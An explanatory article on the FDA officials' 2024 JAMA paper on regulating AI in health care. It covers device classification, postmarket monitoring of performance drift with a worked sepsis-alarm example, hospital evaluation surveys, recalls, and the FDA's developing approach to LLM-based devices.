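# The FDA's 2024 JAMA Article on Regulating AI in Health Care

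## What is the article, and what does it argue?

*FDA Perspective on the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care and Biomedicine* is an article by Haider Warraich, Troy Tazbaz and Robert Califf, three officials of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices. It reviews the agency's history with artificial intelligence (AI) and proposes ten concepts for adapting regulation to the technology. JAMA, the journal of the American Medical Association, published it online as a Special Communication on 15 October 2024 and in print on 21 January 2025.

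Califf had led the FDA as commissioner since February 2022, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens. Tazbaz directed the Digital Health Center of Excellence in the FDA's center for medical devices. Warraich, a cardiologist, was senior clinical advisor for chronic disease. Their seniority made the article a good indication of the agency's thinking at the time. But the article created no rule, and it is not guidance, the FDA's term for documents that formally explain how it interprets the law. Sedgwick (2024), a company that manages product recalls, told businesses that the article had no legal or regulatory implications but recommended that they read it.

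The officials worried most about what happens after a product goes on sale. In a passage that the analyst firm Axendia quotes at length, they contrasted AI with traditional medical products, which generally stay the same wherever a company ships them. Sound studies of a drug can support its use nationwide. An AI tool may work well in one hospital and badly in another, so someone has to keep re-evaluating it, and the officials wrote that this effort "could be beyond any current regulatory scheme".

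### How US law treats medical software

Software counts as a medical device in US law when its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, so a neural network that looks for tumors in X-rays is a device but a similar network that schedules appointments is not. Congress narrowed the definition in 2016 through the 21st Century Cures Act. Knobbe Martens notes that the act excluded, among other software, programs that encourage a healthy lifestyle and are unrelated to treating or preventing a disease.

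The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk, and its *Regulatory Controls* lists the obligations for each. Class I devices carry the least risk and must meet only "general controls", such as registration, labeling, good manufacturing practice and reporting harmful events. Class II devices must also meet special controls, which the FDA writes for each type of device. Class III devices carry the most risk and also need premarket approval, for which the company must submit evidence, often from clinical trials, that the device is safe and effective.

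Premarket approval is the strictest form of premarket review, the FDA's assessment of a product before anyone may sell it. Most AI products take an easier route called the 510(k), after a section of the law. The company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market, usually without running a new clinical trial. A low- or moderate-risk device with no equivalent on the market can take a separate route called De Novo.

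Postmarket monitoring means checking a product's safety and performance once it is in use. General controls require manufacturers to report harmful events, but they do not by themselves require anyone to keep measuring a device's accuracy. This is a considerable gap for software whose accuracy can change between places and over time.

### From office software to defibrillators

The FDA's oversight of AI ranges from none to its strictest review, and the officials gave examples across that range. The agency often does not regulate administrative software. Clinical decision support, which is software that gives clinicians or patients information or recommendations for a care decision, falls in the middle. According to *FDA lists top 10 artificial intelligence regulatory concerns* (2024), a summary of the article by the law firm Hogan Lovells, the FDA's treatment of such software depends on the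 algorithm's risk, particularly when a clinician cannot see how it arrived at a recommendation.

The article's example from the middle of the range is the Sepsis ImmunoScore, made by the Chicago company Prenosis. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection. The software takes up to 22 values from a patient's electronic record, including blood pressure and white blood cell count, and assigns the patient to one of four groups based on the risk of having sepsis or developing it within 24 hours. It is intended for use when clinicians already suspect sepsis and have ordered a blood culture, and they may not rely on the score alone.

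The FDA's classification order (2024), dated 2 April, makes the ImmunoScore a Class II device with special controls. Most of these controls apply before the device is sold. The company had to test the software on data from a representative group of patients, separate from its training data, and break the results down by study site and demographic subgroup. It also had to examine what happens when inputs are missing and show that the intended users could read the score correctly. The label must describe situations in which the device may perform worse than expected.

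One control applies after the device is sold and requires the manufacturer to carry out a plan for monitoring the software's performance in real use, tracing the causes of any change, and telling users how well the device currently works. Existing law therefore allows the FDA to require postmarket monitoring for a single type of AI product. The order covers the whole type, so a rival sepsis tool that later comes to market through the 510(k) route must meet the same controls.

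It was also slow. The statute gives the FDA 120 days to classify a device after such a request, but this order came almost eleven months after the request, though that may include time spent waiting for the company's answers. Meanwhile, MedTech Dive, a trade news site, reported that hospitals were already using sepsis detection tools that the FDA had never reviewed.

The officials' example at the top of the range is an algorithm inside a cardiac defibrillator, which shocks a failing heart back into rhythm. FDA's *How to Study and Market Your Device* includes both life-sustaining products and implants in Class III, so an implanted defibrillator qualifies on both counts. An error in its algorithm can injure or kill a patient before any clinician can overrule it.

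### PAPNET and the growth in numbers

The officials began their history in 1995, when the FDA approved PAPNET, a neural network that helped find signs of cervical cancer in Pap smears. *Artificial Intelligence in Cervical Cancer Screening and Diagnosis* describes how PAPNET re-screened slides that human readers had already judged negative. A second check made sense because the same review estimates that smear screening catches only 50 to 70 percent of high-grade precancerous lesions. By Axendia's account of the JAMA article, PAPNET was more accurate than human pathologists, but few laboratories adopted it because of doubts about its cost-effectiveness. Re-screening adds expense to every negative smear, including the majority that were read correctly the first time.

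AI-enabled medical devices stayed rare for another two decades. In January 2021 the FDA published a five-point action plan that committed it to a regulatory framework tailored to them. By the time of the JAMA article, the agency had authorized "almost 1000", according to the article's abstract, mostly in radiology and cardiology. The FDA's public list supports this figure. It included 950 devices in its last update before publication, as AuntMinnie's *FDA updates its list of AI, machine learning-enabled medical devices* reported, and the agency has since added older devices it had missed. The current version includes 996 decisions up to early August 2024, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a consultancy's guide.

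That version dates from 4 September 2026, according to *CDRH New* (2026), the FDA device center's log of updates. It lists 1,614 devices. *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) counts 1,230 in radiology and 154 in cardiovascular medicine. It also reports that the FDA authorized 1,553 of the total through the 510(k) route and only 21 through premarket approval. The FDA authorized 335 devices in 2025, up from 235 in 2024. These figures are minimums because the agency compiles the list from public summaries and product codes and does not present it as complete.

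Axendia reports from the JAMA article that the FDA received 132 submissions in 2021 for drugs that used AI in their discovery or development, ten times as many as in 2020. RAPS's *FDA officials outline need for oversight of AI in healthcare, biomedicine*, from the news service of a society for regulatory professionals, mistakenly applies the tenfold rise to devices. Knobbe Martens also reports the rise as one in drug submissions, and Mesko's yearly totals show that device authorizations rose only from 114 in 2020 to 130 in 2021.

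Later totals of drug submissions with AI components vary. *Faster but Not Truer, Part 1*, a review from October 2026, gives more than 500 since 2016, while *Methodological and regulatory considerations for causal AI in drug development*, from February 2026, gives more than 800 for the FDA's drug center. The lower number probably comes from an older count, and both totals are of submissions, not approved drugs.

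### The ten concepts

The first item on the list is coordination. The officials wanted US standards for AI to be as compatible as possible with other countries' standards, and noted that the FDA takes part in two international bodies, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum and the International Council for Harmonisation, which works on drugs. US government agencies would also have to coordinate with each other.

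The second concept is keeping up with the pace of change. The officials wrote that AI needs an "adaptive, science-based regulatory scheme", and building one may take more money and new legal powers, which only Congress can grant. In MedTech Dive's reading, the limits of what the FDA can do on its own are a theme of the whole article, and some of them had already become clear in the agency's Software Precertification Pilot. The third concept, flexibility across the spectrum of AI models, is the graded oversight that runs from office software to the defibrillator. The officials thought this oversight would also need to be adapted.

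The fourth concept, AI in medical product development, covers the use of AI to develop products, which may not contain AI themselves. A company can use AI to choose the biological target for a drug, design the compound and predict how the body will process it. Later it can use AI to recruit trial participants, keep them in the trial and analyze the data. RAPS reports that the officials also hoped AI would reveal side effects sooner once a drug is on sale, by finding patterns in large amounts of patient data. They saw "great potential" in these uses but did not endorse particular methods, and a drug discovered with the help of AI still has to pass rigorous clinical trials.

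Trials are a better safeguard for some of these uses than for others. If an AI model proposes a useless compound, the trial will expose it. If the model helps select participants or analyze results, its flaws can distort the trial itself, and a reviewer who does not understand the model may never notice. This helps explain why the article calls for companies to be open about how they used AI and for FDA reviewers to understand the field deeply.

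In a follow-up on the article, Hogan Lovells describes an example of such a review. A company wanted to use "digital twins", computer models that forecast how individual patients' illnesses will progress. FDA staff asked whether the patients in the training data resembled those the company planned to enroll, and whether the model would give consistent scores for the same patient. They also suggested techniques for showing which features of a patient influenced the score. In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI in drug submissions, the FDA took a similar approach, with scrutiny in proportion to risk. In January 2026, the agency and its European counterpart published ten joint principles for AI in drug development.

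The fifth concept is preparation for the unknowns of generative AI, particularly large language models (LLMs), which produce text in reply to open-ended requests. The FDA had not authorized any LLMs, and the officials asked for special tools to assess them. The sixth is life cycle management, which means oversight that continues from design through everyday use, with repeated checks where clinicians use the AI. Under the seventh, the regulated industries do much of that work. The officials presented this as ordinary FDA practice, in which regulation starts with responsible conduct by companies, though they doubted that developers or clinicians were equipped for the task.

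The eighth concept, supply chains, has received less attention than the others. Manufacturers of drugs and devices often hold little stock and depend on suppliers around the world, so a natural disaster in one region can cause hospital shortages in another. The officials thought AI could help companies anticipate shortages or respond quickly to them, especially for generic drugs and low-cost devices. But RAPS and Hogan Lovells both report their warning that AI models are themselves open to outages and shortages, which can disrupt supply chains that rely on them. The officials called for protection against cyberattacks and for "resilient backups". Hospitals that rely on AI in patient care, for example to produce a sepsis score, also need to know what staff will do when the system is unavailable.

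The ninth concept is the balance between large technology companies, start-ups and universities. Large companies have the capital, computing power and expertise to develop AI, while smaller developers may bring fresh ideas. The officials called it a "daunting task" to find ways for all of them to keep their models safe and effective throughout a product's life and in diverse settings. Continued monitoring is the hard part, because much of its cost is the same whether a product has ten customers or a thousand.

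So far small developers have not been shut out. *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, a 2026 study of the FDA's list, found that 576 manufacturers made the 1,430 devices authorized by the end of 2025, an average of about two and a half each. The largest holders are established makers of scanners rather than the technology giants the officials had in mind. IntuitionLabs credits GE HealthCare with 120 authorizations in radiology and Siemens Healthineers with 89. Those numbers reflect a system in which most of the regulatory expense comes before sale and the 510(k) route keeps it low. A duty to monitor every product at every site would add expense after sale, and the burden would be heaviest for a company with one product and a few dozen employees.

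The last concept is the tension between using AI to improve financial returns and using it to improve health. Developers, insurers and hospitals can all profit from AI that does little for patients, for example by making billing more efficient. Innovations that would help patients may also threaten, in the officials' words, "traditional jobs, capital structures, and revenue streams", which gives the people who depend on those a reason to resist. The officials' example, quoted by RAPS, is that many Americans live where primary care is scarce, and algorithms could identify more people who need preventive services, but those services are often unprofitable. The officials called for an "intentional focus on health outcomes", with clinicians staying involved and pressing for good evidence that a tool benefits patients.

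That evidence is scarce. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registries and the medical literature for all 1,357 AI-enabled devices on the FDA's list up to December 2025. Only 34 were linked to a registered prospective trial, and three had been studied for outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death, illness or hospital readmission. Three is very few, even though a search like this will miss trials that do not name the product, and software that only sharpens a scan hardly needs a mortality study.

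The FDA's requirements help explain the number. The special controls for the Sepsis ImmunoScore, though demanding in other respects, require the manufacturer to measure how accurately the software identifies sepsis, but not to run a trial showing that fewer patients die of it. Lunde also blames misaligned financial incentives and the reliance on comparison with older products. A company that can reach the market by showing equivalence has little reason to pay for a trial that might find no benefit.

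## How would AI be checked after it reaches patients, and who would do it?

Unlike a drug, an AI tool can vary in accuracy with the patients, equipment and staff around it. Its accuracy can also change over time (performance drift), so a study completed before sale can't establish whether the tool will be safe at a particular hospital two years later. Someone has to carry out a local evaluation, which measures how the tool performs on that hospital's own patients, and then repeat it. The officials feared that doing this for every device, at every hospital that uses it, was too large a task for existing regulation.

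An AI tool's accuracy can drift even when its software stays the same. HealthExec's *FDA commissioner urges health systems to strengthen AI quality oversight* notes that companies must lock an algorithm as the FDA cleared it. But Nina Kottler, a radiologist at Radiology Partners, told the site that a new scanner or imaging protocol can produce images unlike those in the training data. She thought some of these technical changes might matter more than differences in patients' race and ethnicity. The FDA's *Request For Public Comment*, a 2025 document on measuring AI devices in everyday use, also lists new clinical guidelines and changes in how staff use the tool as causes.

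The officials wrote that hospitals may need an "information ecosystem" like the one that monitors an intensive care patient, RAPS reports. The comparison conveys how constant the checking would have to be but understates how hard it would be. A bedside monitor measures a patient's pulse directly and can sound an alarm within seconds. To measure an AI tool's accuracy, staff have to find out what condition each patient actually had, including patients the tool classified as healthy.

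### An illustration: one sepsis alarm, two hospitals

Suppose a sepsis alarm goes off for 80 of every 100 patients who have sepsis (a sensitivity of 80 percent) and stays silent for 90 of every 100 who do not (a specificity of 90 percent). These numbers are invented. Two hospitals install the alarm, and sepsis is five times as common among patients at Hospital A as at Hospital B.

| Per 1,000 patients | Hospital A (10% have sepsis) | Hospital B (2% have sepsis) |
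|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 100 | 20 |
| Correct alarms | 80 | 16 |
| Missed cases | 20 | 4 |
| False alarms | 90 | 98 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 47% | 14% |

Both hospitals use the same software, with the same sensitivity and specificity. But at Hospital B, six out of seven alarms are false, and nurses who notice this may start to ignore the alarms.

In practice, sensitivity may also differ between hospitals, and measuring it requires many patients. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, the margin of error for a proportion *p* measured in *n* cases is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). To estimate a sensitivity of 80 percent to within 5 percentage points, a hospital therefore needs 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.05², or about 246 patients with sepsis. Hospital A would find that many among about 2,460 patients. Hospital B would have to follow about 12,300 and determine whether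 each one developed sepsis. If it monitors 5,000 patients a year, a single estimate takes about two and a half years, and the alarm's accuracy may have changed by then. Treatment also complicates the count, because a patient who gets antibiotics after an alarm may never develop the sepsis that the software correctly predicted.

This has happened with real sepsis software. *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, a report from the Paragon Health Institute, a free-market think tank, cites a 2021 study of a sepsis model from Epic, the electronic records company. The researchers found that the model's accuracy in hospitalized patients was "substantially worse than the performance reported by its developer".

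### The FDA's existing tools

The FDA's general answer is life cycle management, which it calls the total product life cycle approach. According to *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*, by the law firm Fenwick, the agency first proposed a new regulatory pathway for algorithms that adapt and later moved to detailed recommendations based on the life cycle. The approach helps organize oversight but adds no legal powers.

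The FDA tested a more radical idea in the Software Precertification Pilot, which ran from 2017 to 2022 with nine companies. The agency would assess the company, and a developer with good engineering practices could then release software after a lighter review, or none, while reporting how it performed in use. The FDA concluded that this model would need legislation, because the law doesn't let it clear a device based on its maker's record.

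Congress did change the law on updates at the end of 2022. Paragon explains that a company normally needs a new 510(k) for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, which is slow for software that its developer wants to retrain often. Companies can now submit a predetermined change control plan, which specifies the updates they intend to make, how they will test them and what results the updates must achieve. Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the company can make those updates without another submission. This makes drift easier to correct, but someone still has to detect it.

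Section 522 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act allows the FDA to order a manufacturer to collect and analyze data on a device already on sale. The device must meet at least one of four conditions:

- its failure would be reasonably likely to have serious health consequences;
- it has significant use in children;
- it stays in the body for more than a year;
- it sustains or supports life outside a hospital or similar facility.

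A sepsis alarm might meet the first condition, but software that cleans up scan images probably would not. Even with an order, the manufacturer depends on hospitals for the patient records. Paragon also reports that the FDA considers its authority over postmarket surveillance limited and lacks the resources to expand surveillance much. The agency can require monitoring through the special controls for a type of device, as it did for the Sepsis ImmunoScore, but it has to do this separately for each type.

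None of these tools covers software that the FDA does not review. According to Paragon, such software includes the risk scores that medical records companies supply to their customers and the models that hospitals build for themselves. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that former FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb wants a separate framework for the models hospitals build.

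### Califf's claim about hospitals

In the JAMA article, developers are responsible for the quality of their products, and health systems that adopt AI would build the means to monitor it in use. The FDA keeps a "central role" with a focus on health outcomes, and would develop the tools for ongoing assessment with industry and universities. MedTech Dive reports that the FDA officials did not want to put the burden of monitoring on individual clinicians.

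Califf was blunter in an interview with HealthExec at a cardiology meeting in late 2024. He said that a hospital needs to validate a model continuously on site, and that "there's not a single health system in the U.S." able to do so. He concluded that some bad algorithms were probably already in use.

Califf's main reason was missing data. Continuous validation requires follow-up on everyone the algorithm is used on, and American hospitals often lose track of patients who go elsewhere. Doctors can often retrieve one person's records from another system, but the data that must be combined to calculate sensitivity or specificity are held separately, under different legal agreements. Califf blamed "culture and data hoarding". When he wanted to know how well COVID-19 vaccines were working, he found it quicker to call Israel, which centralizes its health data, than to gather figures from US states.

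Califf compared the arrangement he wanted to food safety. The FDA may inspect a farm only once in five years, and in between it expects the farmer to follow its protocols. In another version, quoted by Paragon, a vegetable grower has to take account of cows contaminating the water upstream. The analogy describes self-regulation with occasional inspection, but farmers have federal food safety rules to follow, and the FDA has no comparable rules for how a hospital should check its AI.

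### How much checking hospitals do

National surveys appear to contradict Califf. In *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) analyzed American Hospital Association data for the federal government's health technology office. Of the 1,587 hospitals using predictive AI in 2024, 82 percent had evaluated it for accuracy, 74 percent had evaluated it for bias, and 79 percent did some evaluation or monitoring after installing it.

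Fewer hospitals checked all or most of their models. Only 71 percent evaluated that many for accuracy, 57 percent did so for bias, and 58 percent evaluated or monitored that many after installation. In 2023, the shares for accuracy and bias were 63 and 44 percent, so checking became more thorough. Very few hospitals said they did nothing, but 18 percent did not know whether they did any evaluation or monitoring after installation. Hospitals reported these figures themselves, usually through the chief information officer, and only 51 percent of hospitals responded. The models include software for billing and scheduling as well as patient care.

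A *Health Affairs* study reported lower figures from the 2023 survey. It found that 61 percent of hospitals with predictive models evaluated them for accuracy and 44 percent for bias, according to the University of Minnesota. MedTech Dive adds that these evaluations used local data. Chang and colleagues report 80 and 73 percent for the same year. The studies probably counted hospitals differently, since the lower figures are close to the shares Chang and colleagues give for hospitals that checked all or most of their models.

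More important for Califf's claim, the survey put evaluation and monitoring after installation into one question. A hospital could answer yes if it tested its sepsis alarm once, a month after switching it on, or if it reviews the alarm's results every week. A single test shows only whether the alarm works on local patients at that time. Califf was talking about repeated measurement that would reveal a later decline, and the survey doesn't show how many hospitals do that, if any. He was right that the capacity is uneven. The *Health Affairs* team found that hospitals with more money and technical expertise were more likely to evaluate their models. Small hospitals like the imaginary Hospital B, which need the longest to collect enough cases, may also have the fewest people to evaluate the results.

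### Recalls and injury reports

If hospitals are not measuring accuracy, failures may still come to light when a company recalls a device or someone reports an injury. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched the 950 AI devices then on the FDA's list to its recall database. They found 182 recalls involving 60 of the devices (6.3 percent). Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of them.

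About 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for 510(k) devices in general. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjustment for company type, specialty and period of clearance. Most failures this early look more like faults that better testing before sale could have caught than the effects of drift. This counts against Califf's remark to HealthExec that "the big deal in AI isn't the pre-market phase". Lee and colleagues suggest requiring prospective studies, or granting clearances that expire unless the company supplies confirming data.

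In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) also looked for warning signs about 903 devices, searching the FDA's adverse event database and safety notices from 18 European countries up to August 2024. Companies had recalled 43 of the devices, typically about 15 months after authorization. The researchers found no report in either source for 826 devices, including 22 of the 43 that were recalled, though a search by product name will miss some reports.

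Among recalled devices, the most commonly reported problems involved how the device was used, such as staff not using the software as the manufacturer expected. These problems affected 12 devices, while 11 had faults in the software's operation and 10 gave unexpected output. The numbers are small, but problems with use are hard to find by testing an algorithm on stored data before sale.

A lack of reports is weak evidence that a device is working. A failure gets reported only if someone notices it and connects it to the software, and a missed diagnosis looks much like bad luck. If the alarm's sensitivity at Hospital B fell from 80 to 60 percent, it would miss eight cases per thousand patients instead of four. Staff might see only a few more patients become very ill.

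### The dispute over who should monitor

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an association of health systems and technology companies, has proposed giving much of the work to a network of independent "assurance laboratories". These laboratories, some nonprofit and some commercial, would pool data from many health systems, test algorithms on the data and publish the results. CHAI would certify them. Tazbaz, one of the three officials, co-wrote the proposal, which JAMA published in December 2023, so he had already supported moving some of this work outside the FDA.

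Paragon lists the objections to the laboratories. Writers affiliated with the Health AI Partnership, a group that works on AI in health systems, warned that large, wealthy institutions could dominate the laboratories, leaving them with data that represents other patients badly. Some members of Congress feared that big technology companies would help judge their competitors' products. It is also unclear who would pay. The objection most relevant to the JAMA article is that testing software on pooled historical data roughly repeats premarket review and cannot show how the alarm will perform at Hospital B.

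A rival proposal would have an AI unit in each hospital validate tools on that hospital's own patients, with outside accreditation modeled on the federal system for clinical laboratories. This is closest to what the officials thought necessary, but most hospitals lack the specialists to do it. Hundreds of hospitals would also repeat the same tests on the same product, with no obvious way to warn each other when one found a problem.

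Paragon's own plan would limit new monitoring to devices that pose a meaningful risk of harm and are unpredictable, meaning that identical inputs can produce different outputs. Devices that keep learning after sale would undergo their premarket tests again one, three, six and twelve months after installation, and then annually. For devices that are unpredictable by design, such as those built on LLMs, hospitals would track errors continuously. Hospitals with the same device would send summary figures to a shared registry, which could show whether a problem was local or general. Participation would be voluntary. In return, companies and hospitals might face less legal liability, and the FDA might offer an easier premarket route to manufacturers that commit to monitoring.

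The narrow scope keeps the plan cheap, but it doesn't address the officials' main worry well. The imaginary sepsis alarm can give identical outputs for identical inputs and still be much less useful at Hospital B. Paragon also considers whether a device's training data resemble the patients it serves, which would bring some tools like this into the plan. Repeating the premarket tests has a similar weakness, because old test cases can reveal changes in the software but not in the patients. Hospitals could add their own cases, but that would add expense that Paragon hopes to avoid.

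### What the FDA has done since

In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on the life cycle of AI-enabled devices, separate from its draft on drug submissions that month. The agency acknowledged that testing before sale may not fully control the risks, because the conditions in which a device works can change. It described what a monitoring plan should contain, including how the company will detect a change in performance, correct it and inform users. As Paragon points out, the FDA encouraged companies to submit such plans but did not generally require them. The agency kept the option of requiring them in some cases.

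The FDA issued its request for comment on 30 September 2025 and accepted answers until 1 December, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input On Real-World Performance Of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025). The agency conceded that companies test many AI devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, and that such tests are not designed to predict how a device will behave in changing conditions. It asked which measures people use, what should trigger a closer look, and what methods already work at scale, but stressed that the request was neither guidance nor a proposal to change policy. Almost a year after the JAMA article, then, the FDA was still looking for a workable method.

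The life cycle guidance was still a draft in October 2026, when the FDA listed finalizing it among its top priorities for fiscal 2027, which runs through September 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). Final guidance would give companies a firmer idea of what the FDA expects but would not bind them as a regulation does. The FDA also asked about postmarket monitoring in its August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI.

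The FDA has since hired ECRI, a patient safety nonprofit, to monitor how AI devices perform in use. ECRI (2026) announced the contract on 3 December 2026. Its chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, had described the work at a conference two weeks earlier, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). ECRI was then looking for hospitals to help develop the method, and had begun receiving reports of AI problems through its existing network for device faults. Schabacker also urged hospitals to decide in advance who has the authority to take a failing device out of service.

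According to *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*, a physician's blog post (Yesil, 2026), ECRI will recruit hospitals until March 2027, analyze 12 months of data and publish the results on public dashboards. If the 12 months begin when recruitment ends, full results will not arrive before spring 2028.

By pooling data, ten hospitals the size of Hospital B could follow 12,300 patients in about three months. But the result would be an average, so one hospital where the alarm works badly could easily go unnoticed. The hospitals that volunteer are also likely to be those with staff to spare.

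## What did the article say about large language models, and what has the FDA done since?

Most of the JAMA article discusses AI in general, but one section covers LLMs. According to MedTech Dive, the FDA officials warned that LLMs can have "unforeseen, emergent consequences" even when they are used for modest tasks. For example, a program that only summarizes a doctor's notes can hallucinate, or produce false content that looks genuine, such as a diagnosis that nobody discussed during the visit. The officials called for tools that assess LLMs in the settings where people will use them, to spare clinicians much of the work of catching such errors.

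The FDA had not authorized any LLM at the time. Since then it has taken advice from outside experts at two public meetings, cleared at least one product whose maker says it uses LLMs, and published a discussion paper on how it might review such products. It has not yet issued guidance on them.

### Why LLMs are hard to review

The Sepsis ImmunoScore takes a fixed list of values and can only return a risk group, so a tester can compare each result with what happened to the patient. An LLM accepts whatever the user types. The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a background paper for the first of the two meetings, acknowledges that nobody can test every possible input. A small change in wording can change the answer, and some products are designed to vary their answers to the same question, so one correct answer in a test is weak evidence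 that the next patient will get a correct answer.

Many companies also build their products on a foundation model, a general-purpose model trained by another company. The FDA's paper notes that one such model could support both a program that finds tumor tissue in a biopsy image and a chatbot that discusses the pathology report. The device company remains responsible for safety, even though it may not know what data the model was trained on and the model's developer may change the model after the FDA has reviewed the device.

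These features also make the 510(k) route harder to use. The FDA expected that a generative AI device would probably differ from an older device in ways that raise new safety questions, even if both had the same purpose. It would then need another route, such as De Novo.

### Intended use and general-purpose chatbots

Whether software is a device depends on its intended use. The company's claims are evidence of that use, and the product's design and the circumstances in which the company distributes it can be too.

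This test works well for a sepsis score but badly for ChatGPT. A company can offer a chatbot for general use, make no medical claims and argue that the product is not a device, even though it will discuss a user's symptoms at length. But the FDA says that software giving patients individual diagnoses or treatment recommendations is a focus of its oversight, and a chatbot may give these when asked. The agency has not said when a general-purpose chatbot counts as a device.

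An LLM can also make a product subject to FDA device oversight without anyone intending it. The FDA gives the example of an app that looks up published interactions between herbs and drugs. The agency considers this low risk and generally does not enforce device rules against it. With generative AI, the same app might tell a patient to take a different combination, which is treatment advice. The officials' own example of a risky LLM, one that summarizes patient visits, may similarly fall outside device review until a summary includes a made-up diagnosis, because the FDA lists help with clinical documentation among administrative uses.

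### The November 2024 meeting

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, whose advice does not bind the agency, first met on 20 and 21 November 2024. According to the FDA's *Summary Minutes for Day 2* (2024), an agency official confirmed that none of the AI-enabled devices authorized by then used generative AI.

According to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2024), the committee said companies should tell the FDA which foundation model they use, what limits they place on inputs and outputs, and how the device is known to fail. Testing before sale should measure how often the device hallucinates, how consistent its results are, and how it performs in different groups of patients. The application should include a plan for postmarket monitoring, especially if the company knows little about the foundation model. The committee worried that humanlike text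 would encourage people to rely on a device too much, and considered it essential to have a trained human in the loop.

The radiologist Nina Kottler gave the panel evidence on how well human checking works. Expert radiologists reviewed 3,000 reports for which generative AI had drafted the impression, the part that states the conclusions. They found clinically significant errors in 4.8 percent of the drafts. After the radiologists responsible for the reports had edited them, the rate was 1 percent, though another passage in the minutes gives 0.5 percent. Checking therefore reduced the error rate by about 80 to 90 percent. But these checkers were specialists who could look at the images themselves, unlike a patient using a chatbot at home, and their checking takes time that the JAMA article hoped to save.

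Dale Webster of Google said that monitoring at scale still needed slow and expensive human judgment. Software could count wrong labels on images, but there was no standard measure of whether a written answer was correct.

### Mental health devices and chatbots

The committee's second meeting, on 6 November 2025, covered generative AI in digital mental health devices. FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) defines these as digital products intended to diagnose, treat or prevent a psychiatric condition, including those that improve access to mental health professionals. The committee discussed the devices' benefits and risks, what evidence they should need before sale, and how to monitor them afterward. ICT&health's *FDA assesses AI-driven digital mental health devices* (2025) reports that members saw significant promise but warned that people are easily influenced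 by what an AI tells them. Members also worried about the difficulty of monitoring suicidal thoughts and the effects of long-term use.

The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) reports that the chair, Ami Bhatt, opened by explaining that the committee would not focus on broadly available generative AI tools. Yet *Harvard Business Review* ranked therapy and companionship as the leading use of generative AI in 2025, and by OpenAI's own figures, released in October of that year, over a million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT each week. *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*, a mid-2026 commentary by the law firm Steptoe, cites both findings and adds that the FDA had not authorized any AI-enabled device for mental health.

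Other authorities have started to act. Steptoe notes that Illinois banned therapy provided by AI in August 2025 and that Rhode Island did the same in June 2026. Pennsylvania has sued Character.AI, alleging that its chatbots posed as licensed psychiatrists, and a San Francisco court is handling a dozen lawsuits over ChatGPT's alleged role in suicides and other mental health harms. These measures can penalize companies or ban products, but they do not require products to be tested before people use them.

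### UpDoc, a cleared device with an LLM

On 25 June 2026, the California company UpDoc announced that the FDA had cleared its diabetes app, which the company describes as the first FDA-cleared medical software to use patient-facing LLMs. The FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database shows that the agency received an application for UpDoc on 29 September 2025 and cleared it on 23 December as a drug dose calculator.

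The claim about LLMs comes from the company. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes a "Conversation Service" and says patients can report data by voice or text, but never mentions LLMs. Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares FDA submissions, at first said in *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) that the company's announcement might be about a later clearance. Innolitics has since treated the announced product and the one in the FDA summary as the same, and so does Steptoe.

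The product is available only on prescription, for adults with type 2 diabetes. A clinician chooses the insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood glucose targets and the rules for adjusting the dose. The patient reports glucose readings, meals and symptoms, and the software calculates instructions from the clinician's plan. The calculation is deterministic, so the same data always produce the same dose.

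Innolitics infers that the LLM handles the conversation and converts what the patient says into data for the calculator. If so, the main danger is a recording error. If a patient reports a reading of 115 and the LLM records 150, the calculator will apply the clinician's rules to the wrong number.

UpDoc reached the market through the 510(k) route despite the FDA's doubts in 2024. The company compared it with d-Nav, an older insulin dosing program. The FDA's comparison lists the supported insulins as the difference in device characteristics and does not mention the conversational software there. The company submitted software documentation and studies of whether patients and clinicians could use the app safely, but the entry for clinical studies is "Not applicable".

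The FDA also authorized a change control plan that lets UpDoc add languages and new ways to enter data, provided that dosing stays deterministic, so the plan would not cover letting an LLM choose the dose. The FDA has therefore accepted the use of an LLM alongside a clinical decision without having to settle how it would test an LLM that makes the decision.

### The August 2026 discussion paper

The FDA took up that problem in a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, released on 18 August 2026. The paper states that it is not draft or final guidance and that it proposes no change in policy. It does not address whether the FDA would need new legal powers.

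The paper places each function of a device on two axes, which Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes in detail. The first is how independently the function acts. The least independent functions provide neutral information, such as a cardiovascular risk score. More independent ones tell the user what to do, then act under a clinician's supervision, and the most independent act alone. The second axis is how harmful it would be to rely on a wrong output.

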